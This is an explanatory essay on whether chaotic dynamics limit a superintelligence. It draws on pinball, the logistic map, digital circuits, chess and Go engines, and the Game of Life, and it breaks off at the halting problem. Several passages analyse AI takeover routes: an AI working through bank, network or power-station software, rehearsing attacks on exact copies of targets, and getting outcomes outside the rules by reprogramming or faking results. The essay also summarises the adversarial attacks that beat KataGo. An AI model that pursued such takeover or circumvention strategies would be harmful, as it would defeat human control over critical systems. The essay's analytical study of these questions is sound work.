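# Does chaos limit a superior intelligence in software, networks, ciphers and formal games?

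## The chaos objection and why digital systems seem to escape it

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Two atmospheres that differ by less than any instrument could detect will have different storms in different places within a few weeks, so nobody issues a useful forecast for a particular afternoon two months away. More recently, chaos has come up in arguments about superintelligence (an AI whose cognitive abilities far exceed any human's) and takeover (an AI system gaining control over decisive resources or institutions against the will of the people who hold them). The chaos objection is the argument that chaotic dynamics limit what any intelligence can predict, and so what it can achieve. On this view, a mind vastly better than a human one could predict only slightly further ahead, and people have less to fear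 from it than they suppose.

Computers look like an exception. A program's state consists of bits, which anybody with access can copy without error, and running the program again from the same bits normally gives the same result. Chess positions and encrypted messages are also discrete and can be copied exactly. Banks, telephone networks and power stations run on software, so an AI that attempted a takeover might work through these systems and never have to forecast anything like the weather. Whether that would work depends on what limits a clever agent inside a digital system, and chaos is only one possible limit.

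### The argument from AI Impacts

The most developed version of the objection is *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It starts from a passage published in 1814 by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. Such an intellect would see the future as clearly as the past. If the world worked that way, more intelligence would always bring more foresight.

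Heninger and Johnson argue that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present fails to yield even approximate knowledge of the future. They don't dispute that exact knowledge of the present might yield exact knowledge of the future, but physical measurement only ever supplies approximate knowledge. Instruments have finite precision, theories hold in the regimes where people have tested them, and at smaller scales there are thermal noise and quantum effects. Heninger and Johnson allow the intelligence unlimited computing power and memory and bind it only by the laws of physics, so any ceiling they find applies to lesser minds too. They note that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. They conclude that a chaotic system offers "diminishing returns to intelligence".

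Proponents of the chaos objection acknowledge that greater intelligence still brings some benefit, even if the returns diminish. The statistics of chaotic motion often remain predictable when the details do not, just as July is reliably warmer than January in Amsterdam. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even the averages can be impossible to predict.

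A short formula shows how strong the effect is. Let δ be the error in the agent's knowledge of the starting state, and let λ be the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which such errors grow. After a time t the error is about δ·e^(λt). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, then setting the two equal gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where T is the prediction horizon, the time after which the initial uncertainty has grown too large for a useful forecast. The logarithm does all the damage. Making the measurement ten times better adds a fixed amount to T, and making it ten times better again adds only the same amount once more.

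Exponential growth of errors isn't enough to make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further requirements. The system must be nonlinear, and it must be deterministic, which means that the same state and input always give the same next state. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Chaos* gives the equation dx/dt = x as an example of exponential growth without chaos. Its solutions separate exponentially, but they run off to infinity and don't look random. Chaotic motion usually stays inside a bounded region, so paths that separate must also fold back among one another.

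Determinism, which is part of that definition, can't be the reason computers escape chaos, although people often say it is. The equations of the weather are deterministic too.

### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through the argument using a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is level and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

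If two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart, hit the same disk, they strike it at points where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. A path that would pass the centre of the disk at distance b hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so the two angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles this difference, and the balls leave on paths that diverge by 2dθ. After crossing a gap of at least L, they are at least 2L·dθ apart. Since cos θ never exceeds 1, the new separation is at least 2L/R times the old one. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5.

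So the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. Twelve bounces multiply an initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, by 5^12, or roughly 244 million, which makes it about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk dead centre, the other can miss it completely. The formula gives the same answer, with λ = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per bounce. It also shows that greater precision extends the horizon only slightly. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre gives a horizon of about six bounces, and making it ten thousand times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds about six more.

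Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit on precision set by quantum mechanics, which seems too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and velocity can both be known, but the limit is looser for heavier objects. For an 80-gram steel ball that bounces about every twentieth of a second, the best compromise between the two puts the uncertainty in position somewhere near 10^-17 metres, far below the size of an atom. With that value, his formula gives a prediction horizon of about 22 bounces instead of 12. The correction barely weakens his argument that large gains in precision extend prediction only slightly, since measuring ten million times more precisely, which no pinball engineer will ever do, adds only about ten bounces.

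This implies less about playing pinball than one might expect, as Heninger mostly concedes. Professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper, sending it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and then repeating the shot.

A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), concedes more. It uses three games to illustrate different kinds of skill. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly. In chess they don't, and machines have been better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, planning beyond a few bounces is impossible for anyone. Chaos limits performance only in pinball. The page also notes that designed objects tend not to be chaotic, because it is hard to design something whose behavior you can't predict, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a natural system or steer it.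 AI Impacts therefore expects there to be fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

The objection does rule out one kind of story about superintelligence. In it, a boxed AI chooses a sentence that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in the destruction of humanity. No intelligence could forecast such a chain, because sooner or later it runs through something chaotic. AI Impacts admits that few people base their fears on this story. Other writers had argued that, because intelligence has little value in long-range planning, humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, but AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. The objection is therefore modest, and it seems to apply even less to computers because they are so thoroughly designed.

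### One equation, run two ways

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* claims much more. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from the FLAIRS conference on artificial intelligence, the conclusion is that superintelligent machines may be "only minimally, if at all" more capable than people. Half of the case concerns search in games such as chess. The other half concerns chaos, and its main exhibit is an equation so small that anyone can run it:

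x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

Each value in a sequence can be computed by squaring the previous value and subtracting 1.9. From a start of 0.5, the next values are −1.65, 0.8225 and about −1.2235, and the sequence keeps moving between −2 and 2 without ever settling into a pattern. Each step multiplies a small error in the current value, x, by roughly 2x, so the error shrinks when x is near zero and grows when x is far from zero, but on average it grows.

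Suppose first that x is the position of a physical object in metres, that each step takes a second, and that the starting position is measured to within one ångström (10^-10 metres). The paper plots the paths from 0.5 and 0.5000000001, which diverge at around step 44. If the horizon is defined more strictly as the time until the prediction is off by more than 50%, it is 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer extends it to 74 seconds. The paper takes measurement to be impossible below the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, and even at that precision the horizon is only 3.14 times as long as at one ångström. These figures imply that errors grow by a factor of about 1.7 per step. A similar experiment on three bodies moving under gravity gives a horizon of 1,865 seconds at one ångström and 10,394 seconds at the Planck length.

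Better forecasting software does little to change this, because the data never contained the missing information. *How chaotic is chaos?*, a post on the blog Stochastic Lifestyle, criticizes machine-learning papers for overstating how accurately their methods can predict chaotic systems.

A program that runs the same equation for ten thousand steps from 0.5 will produce the same final value, to the last digit, every time it runs on the same machine. The Lyapunov exponent is unchanged, but the starting error δ is now zero, because a computer can copy a number exactly, while a physical measurement always has some error. As δ goes to zero in the horizon formula, T goes to infinity.

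Two properties make this possible. The program's state is discrete, meaning that its possible values are separate and countable, so an agent can have every bit of it right. The run is also reproducible, meaning that someone can copy the system and run it again with an identical result.

A computer is a physical object, so its discreteness needs an explanation. Its bits are voltages, which are continuous, noisy and slightly different on every run. The explanation has to show why this noise doesn't build up over billions of operations the way it does over twelve bounces.

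Small errors don't build up in a digital circuit because every logic gate cleans up its input. In the TTL chips widely used in the 1970s, a gate sending a 0 had to output no more than 0.4 volts, and the next gate had to read anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A gate sending a 1 had to output at least 2.4 volts, and the next gate had to read anything from 2.0 volts up as a 1. A signal could therefore pick up 0.4 volts of noise and still be read correctly, and the next gate would send out a clean voltage. Within the allowed ranges, the output hardly depends on the exact input voltage. The pinball disk multiplies an error by five, but a gate multiplies it by much less than one, so noise that enters at one gate is suppressed at the next. Occasionally a disturbance, such as a cosmic-ray particle, is large enough to flip a bit, but this is rare, and error-correcting memory repairs most of the flips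 that occur in it.

A second difference between the program and the mathematical equation is that the program has a finite number of states. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so if it is deterministic and receives no new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever. Strictly speaking, then, no closed digital computer is chaotic. This guarantee has little practical use, because one gigabyte of memory has more than 2^8,000,000,000 states, and a loop of that length would take longer to complete than the universe will last. An agent benefits instead from being able to repeat a run at will.

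Small number formats make the repetition easy to see, along with a real defect of digital arithmetic. Take the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", which is chaotic for ordinary real numbers. A computer that starts at 0.8125 gets 0.625, 0.25, 0.5, 0, and then 0 for ever. Computers store numbers as fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and each doubling removes one binary digit until none remain. Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang studied a family of rules of this kind using all four billion or so single-precision numbers (University of Amsterdam, 2019). The computer's results were totally wrong for some settings, and for others they looked plausible but were off by as much as 15%. The researchers say double precision would not fix the problem.

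Rounding errors also grow in the little equation from the FLAIRS paper. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so rounding acts much like a starting error of 10^-16. By around step 70 or 80, the program's values are unrelated to the true solution, although it produces the same wrong values on every run.

Coveney's result is one more obstacle for an agent trying to forecast a storm or a chemical reaction, since its simulation may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. But if the agent wants to predict what a certain program will do, the rounding errors are part of the program's behavior. A copy of the program makes the same errors in the same places, so it predicts the original perfectly, even if both represent the atmosphere badly.

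The program is still as sensitive as the equation. If the last binary digit of the starting value is changed, the outputs will be unrelated after the same 70 or 80 steps. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose work in the 1960s gave the "butterfly effect" its name, discovered this sensitivity when he re-ran a weather model on a computer with rounded numbers and got a quite different forecast. With all the digits, he would have got the old forecast back. An agent that is missing one bit of a program's state can therefore predict as poorly as one whose measurement of a physical system is off by an ångström.

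Some software isn't reproducible by default. The result of computer addition can depend slightly on the order. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Large language models, which run AI chatbots, add enormous numbers of terms on parallel processors, in an order that can vary between runs. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network's chaotic dynamics then amplify these last-digit differences until the model's behaviour changes visibly. So chaos does get into digital systems when the physical timing of the processors affects which bits come next. Software that fixes the order of the additions prevents this.

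### Does the objection work even where there is chaos?

Critics have also disputed the chaos objection for physical systems, and their replies matter for digital ones because an agent that attacks a computer will often have to deal with something physical too.

The most criticized claim in Heninger's essay is that you cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well if you cannot predict what will happen. The professional pinball players he describes refute it, because they perform consistently well for hours even though nobody can predict the ball past a few bounces. They do this by intervening before the error has had time to grow. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and needed it to arrive within 1 cm of the right spot on the next disk. Errors grow fivefold per bounce, so each nudge would have to place the ball to within 2 mm, whether it was the twelfth bounce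 or the twelve-hundredth. A forecaster who could not touch the ball after launch would need atomic precision to predict just the first dozen bounces.

Control, then, does not need long forecasts, and may hardly need forecasts at all. An upside-down pendulum falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough, and no prediction is involved. Control does need a way to observe the system and act on it repeatedly, at least as fast as the errors grow. Heninger's idealised table has no flipper among the three disks, so the 12-bounce limit holds for anyone who plays by the rules. AI Impacts similarly notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but have to keep adjusting what they do from day to day.

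An agent also does not have to play by the rules. A person who badly needed a high score on a pinball machine could open the back and reprogram it, drag the ball about with a magnet, pay a professional to play, or fake a photograph of the scoreboard. A theorem about bouncing balls may limit how well anyone can play the game as designed, but it does not rule out these other ways of getting the score, which is usually what an agent wants.

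Another objection is that the argument proves too much. It holds that planning achieves little because plans need predictions and chaos, which is everywhere, defeats prediction. None of this is specific to AI, so if it were sound it would also apply to humans, who have nevertheless landed on the Moon and wiped out smallpox. To save the conclusion, a defender has to add that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, so that a superintelligence would find only the chaotic remainder. That is a strong claim that nobody has come close to showing, and it would imply that human science will soon run out of discoveries.

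This complaint applies more strongly to the FLAIRS paper than to AI Impacts. The paper measures intelligence by how far ahead an agent can forecast a chaotic equation, which leaves out nearly everything people use intelligence for. It also includes a counterexample to its own reassurance, a machine that can dominate trading by forecasting the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals. In a contest, the size of the lead may hardly matter as long as the other side can't close it.

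The objection still has some force after these replies. A plan that has to be right the first time, runs for months without correction, and depends on how weather or crowds behave will probably fail, whoever made it. But the replies show that a capable agent would seldom choose such a plan.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of AI, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the idea that a very powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics and proposes asking of each task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" In biology he finds three things that limit what intelligence can do: poor data, slow physical experiments, and what he calls intrinsic complexity, which makes it hard to intervene in a living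 cell precisely or predictably. He expects intelligence to find ways around most such limits in time, though he treats physical laws as absolute. Amodei thus treats unpredictability as one limit among several, and he estimates that AI could still fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten.

His way of asking the question also works well for software, but the answer is very different. A biologist may wait months for an animal experiment, whereas an experiment on a program consists of running it, which can take less than a second.

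### Four things that can still stop an agent

If chaos gives little protection to a system made of bits, other things may give a great deal. Four questions bring them out.

An agent can predict a digital system arbitrarily far ahead only if it knows the system's exact state. Often some of that is hidden state, which affects the system's behaviour but which the agent cannot see, such as a password, an opponent's cards or the configuration of a server inside a company's network. Chaos can even help the defender keep state hidden. AI Impacts lists dice and other physical random-number generators among the technologies that rely on chaos, and no amount of thought will reconstruct a secret key that comes from a good generator of this kind.

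It also matters whether the agent can test its plan on an exact copy of the target. Anyone can download a popular web browser and attack it in private ten thousand times, with no penalty for failed attempts. An exact copy of a particular power station's control room is much harder to get. An agent with only a rough replica starts with an error of unknown size, which puts it back in something like the situation Heninger describes.

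A superior intelligence may be unable to compute a winning move in time. In chess, both players can see the whole position and the rules determine the best move, but no one can search every continuation. This obstacle is called computational hardness, which means that known facts determine the answer but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Computational hardness has nothing to do with measurement, so perfect knowledge of the state doesn't remove it. Whether extra intelligence helps depends on whether there is a shortcut to discover.

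People and physical events outside the rules can also change the outcome. A model of a network can predict what the machines will do with each packet, but not whether an engineer will notice something odd and pull out a cable. AI Impacts, in its page on chaos in humans, accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, but finds that chaos is possible at all or nearly all the scales relevant to the rest. Machinery introduces friction, heat and turbulence. Chaos can therefore enter a plan that began as pure code through people or machinery, and an agent that wants to change more than a computer's memory will have to deal with at least one of them.

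## Chess and Go: how far skill can go in a fully known game

In Go, two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In both Go and chess, the players see the whole position and nothing happens by chance. Moving one chess pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw, but both players can see where the pawn is. If chaos were the only limit on intelligence, a clever enough player would play both games perfectly.

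Nobody does, because the games are too big. Picture the starting position as the root of a tree, with a branch for every legal move, a further branch for every reply, and so on down to the positions where the game is over. Give each final position a value for the player whose turn it is: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every earlier position p then gets its value from the positions one move later:

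v(p) = the largest value of −v(q), over all positions q that one move can reach

The minus sign is needed because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Working backwards to the root gives the result of perfect play, so chess and Go each have a definite result. But a typical chess position allows about 35 moves, and a game may last 80 moves counting both sides, which makes roughly 10^123 possible games. Go has about 250 options per move and games of about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360.

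Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is computationally hard. In the worst case, the time needed to determine whether a player can force a win from a given position must grow exponentially with n. The theorem does not apply to the ordinary eight-by-eight board, where there may be a shortcut that nobody has found.

### Solved games and endgame tables

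Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta solved it in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The group built databases that give the exact result of every position with few pieces left. The University of Alberta's *Endgame Databases* lists 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces, and the final proof used databases of up to ten. The group also searched forward from the starting position until every line they needed reached a position in the databases. To prove that a player can force at least a draw, they needed only one good reply to each possible move by the opponent, so the forward search had to examine only about 10^14 positions.

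Chess players have part of such a proof, covering the endgame. An endgame tablebase lists the exact result of every position with a given number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate. They first mark the positions where one side has already won, then those where a player can move into one of these, and so on until there are no new positions to mark. The complete tables for seven pieces cover about 4.2 × 10^14 positions. They took up around 140 terabytes in 2012, and a later, compressed version takes up over 18 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*.

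Chess has about 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set from 2025, covering positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way to promotion. The set fills 63 tebibytes. It covers only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but includes about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games. One comes from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took some thirty years to show convincingly that Black had exactly one drawing move, which anybody can now look up in the set.

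The full set of eight-piece tables is a long way off. Ronald de Man, who designed the standard tablebase format, estimates its size at 1.5 to 2 petabytes. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), written under the name syzygy, he reported generating two of the 2,520 tables, one of them for the unlikely case of a king and six knights against a lone king. He now thinks the computation is "quite doable" and sees storage as the real problem.

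Where a table exists, no amount of skill can improve on it. A superintelligence playing a seven-piece ending could do no better than anyone who looks up the moves online. But John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist, estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, some 10^28 times as many as there are with eight pieces. He also computed the number for Go, which is about 2 × 10^170. Nobody will ever store a table of Go, because the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms.

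### How an engine wins without reaching the end

A chess engine searches the tree to a limited depth and estimates who stands better in each position it reaches there. It then passes these estimates back up with the rule above, as if they were final results. Stockfish, the strongest engine on most lists, saves work by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If it tries the best moves first, it can look d moves ahead, with b options at each move, by examining about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d, so the same effort lets it search twice as deep.

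Chess engines' estimates of a position used to come from rules that people wrote by hand. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* recounts how, in 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to judge positions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, relied on one from the start. Its network learned by playing against itself, and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts the total at over 2.5 billion games by June 2024. This training works so well because the practice board is an exact copy of the real one. The resulting estimates are still guesses, but an engine only needs better ones than its opponent to win.

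They are much better than any human's. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that runs matches between engines, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In the Elo system, which both lists use, a player who is d points ahead should score on average

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

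per game, with half a point for a draw. A lead of 988 points gives 0.997, so Carlsen could expect about one draw in 150 games. That figure is only illustrative, since engines earn their ratings against other engines and the two scales have no fixed relation. On another CCRL list, for a form of chess that shuffles the starting pieces, *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) has Stockfish 18 at 4103.

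Machines overtook people later in Go than in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016, and a stronger version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

### Does more search still help?

The half of *Limits of the Technological Singularity* that isn't about chaos uses the chess engine Stockfish to argue that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Winning percentages are a poor scale when one player always wins, so the paper compares moves instead. Stockfish played itself 100 times, stopping each game after 20 moves to give a midgame position. It then chose a move in each midgame position several times, with the number of positions it could examine doubling each time. The paper compared these choices with the three best moves from a search of 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which took about four hours.

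At first, more search brought the engine's choices closer to this standard, but the improvement then levelled off. A search of 2^23 positions was as likely to match the standard as one of 2^30, which is 128 times larger. Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only 5% of the time. The paper infers from this that exponential increases in search bring modest gains.

A doubling that rarely changes the move may still often change the result. If it changes 5% of moves, it changes two on average in a game where each side makes forty. If the moves are independent, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Many of these changes will be between equally good moves, but one that avoids a losing blunder decides the game, and the experiment counts both kinds the same. According to the paper, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one,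 will win 60–70% of games.

The flat part of the curve also can't support an argument about people, because the experiment compares superhuman players with one another. The curve flattens at half a million positions, which Stockfish searches in about a second or less, and with that much search it already plays better than any human.

The test also varies only the amount of search, and it uses the same program to produce the answers and to mark them. If Stockfish misjudges some type of position, searching further with the same judgement may never reveal the error. An earlier 1,000-game match, which DeepMind published in 2018, was a much better test. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish and lost 6, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The FLAIRS paper mentions this match and replies that neural networks stop improving too. Perhaps they do, but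 AlphaZero had already made a large improvement that Stockfish's thousandfold advantage in search could not match.

### The ceiling set by draws

The other 839 games of that match were draws, which points to a more serious limit. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even an infinitely intelligent player can score only 50% against an opponent who makes no losing mistakes.

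Top chess engines are now close enough to perfect play that a stronger one can still draw most of its games. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports a test in which Stockfish 18 played 27,000 games against nine strong engines. It won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398, for a score of 63.8%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Yet it won 86% of the games that had a winner. Against Stockfish 15, which was released in 2022 and is far stronger than any human, it won 916 games and lost 142. Balanced openings produce too many draws to show which engine is better, so testers often start such matches from openings that favour one side and have each engine play both sides.

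A player can rely on drawing against a top chess engine only if they also play close to perfectly. Engines draw with each other because neither makes a mistake large enough to lose. People do make such mistakes, even when they start with a large advantage.

### Starting a rook down

Odds games, in which the stronger player begins with a piece missing, measure how much disadvantage skill can overcome. Ordinary engines play them badly because their search assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so when a knight is missing, every move looks about equally lost. Leela's developers added a setting called contempt, which makes the search allow for a weaker opponent and prefer positions where a person is likely to go wrong. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) connects the setting with Leela's first big knight-odds match, which Navara, a Czech grandmaster, won 7–3.

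The developers then trained a network specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds added per move. The new network started each game without a knight and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2.

People did better in slower games. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, lost a 14-game match at knight odds with one win, seven draws and six losses. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), all six losses came in the ten blitz games, played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, so he lost none of the four slower games. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2473, had an hour plus 30 seconds a move and beat Leela 4.5–3.5. VnExpress reports that he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical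 pawns, a known weakness of engines.

Hikaru Nakamura, now within 12 points of Carlsen's rating, did worse at blitz. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. He drew a match in which Leela had no queen, although each side had only about a minute per game.

The best test at slow time limits took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Seventeen players, from strong club level to international master (the title below grandmaster), had an extra rook and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that every human winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and that some players lost with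 92%. A player with a winning position must keep playing well until the end, and Leela's odds network is good at making that difficult. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds bots, estimates from these games that at slow time limits Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

In the latest completed challenge recorded in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the Leela bot started without its queen and its opponents started without one knight. They played more than 400 blitz games at three minutes plus one second a move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the challenge and was the only titled player to come out ahead of the bot, by 20–14. Players who beat the bot needed more than 70 moves on average.

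So skill can make up for a lot of missing material, but how much depends heavily on how long the weaker side has to think. At rook odds, Kaufman estimates the difference between blitz and slow chess at about 600 rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives an early rule of thumb of about 70 rating points for each pawn's worth of material given up. The Jerusalem estimates imply a higher figure at slow time limits, with 200 points for giving up a rook instead of a knight, a difference of 1.6 pawns on the same scale. If the stronger side gives up enough pieces, any competent player will beat it. Even in a game with no chaos or hidden information, predicting the winner therefore requires knowing what each side starts with, even when one is vastly superior.

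Events outside the rules also had a small effect on results. Leela's computer crashed during a Jerusalem game that it had started without either knight, and the human got a draw from a position that Kaufman thought would probably have been too hard to defend.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

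The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when the researchers let KataGo examine ten million positions per move. It relies on tricks rather than good play. In the main one, it builds a small, safe group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as secure until it can no longer be saved, and the attacker captures a large part of the board. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

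KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each defence helped against known attacks, but the researchers then trained new attackers against the improved programs. The new attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on the extra positions, 81% against a version that had gone through many rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one built on a different kind of neural network. Most of the new attacks were again variations on the ring.

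A superhuman player of a deterministic game can still have a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly. Ratings measure average strength and are a poor guide to the worst case, and a program whose network no longer changes will keep making the same mistake until somebody retrains it. Exact copies of KataGo let it become strong through self-play, and they also let much weaker players search for its flaws in private. This offers some comfort to anyone who fears a superior machine, but the attackers needed a huge number of practice games against their target, and a person facing an unfamiliar AI for the first time would have none.

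### Are games a poor guide to the world?

In *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods, they say, even the best planner must rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If the top jobs that require long-term planning don't go to the cleverest people, an AI running a company might have little advantage over a human executive with AI advisers.

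AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself difficult. The Swedish figures also have another explanation. If executives need charm as well as intelligence, and few people have both in full, companies will accept somewhat less intelligence to get charm. Differences among Swedes are also weak evidence about a mind outside the human range.

Chess casts doubt on the sharp distinction between short-term and long-term goals. An engine can seldom calculate from the opening to the end of the game. It wins by looking a limited distance ahead and choosing slightly better moves dozens of times, so that the advantages accumulate. Barak and Edelman could fairly answer that an engine's evaluation of distant consequences comes from millions or billions of finished games, and that nobody has a comparable record of companies or wars followed from start to finish.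 That seems to me the better argument for their position, but it concerns a lack of practice rather than chaos.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation, where people are weak. They accept that machines easily beat people at chess, and that a human working with an engine can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. Most real tasks, in their view, don't need such speed, and where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part. They also expect human performance in many fields to be near a limit set by randomness in the world. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

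Speed explains less of the gap than this suggests. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that picks its move without exploring any line of play. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. Its training depended on speed, because it learned from the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions in ten million games, but during play it relied on something closer to judgement than to calculation. The comparison with people who have AI help also assumes that the AI is on their side. People playing against an engine need another engine about as strong.

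Chess contains no randomness of the relevant kind, so the predictions about elections and persuasion have to be judged on evidence from those fields. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they compare how machines practise. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play to surpass every human at chess, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car's mistakes happen on real roads and can kill people. The difference is whether a machine can fail millions of times without doing harm, which is also possible in some tasks that are not games.

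## Cellular automata and small programs: exact rules without a shortcut to the outcome

The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, one step at a time, by the same fixed rule. Chess is hard to solve because both players have so many moves to choose from, but Life has no players and no choices. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

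Conway's Game of Life is discrete, deterministic and reproducible, and a child with squared paper can work out each step of a small pattern. One stray cell can wreck an elaborate pattern, but the damage spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction. The number of affected cells therefore grows no faster than the square of the time, whereas errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. An agent that can see the whole grid would also know about every stray cell. Even with exact rules and exact knowledge of the grid, Life is still hard to foresee.

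In Life, five cells can form a glider, a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, dates the glider to 1969 and the first glider gun, which fires an endless stream of them, to 1970. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0, and colliding streams can act as logic gates. Enough gates make a computer, and Conway published a proof in 1982 that such a computer can be universal, meaning that it can run any program, given enough time and memory. So anyone who could predict every Life pattern could also predict every program.

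### No program can predict all the others

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

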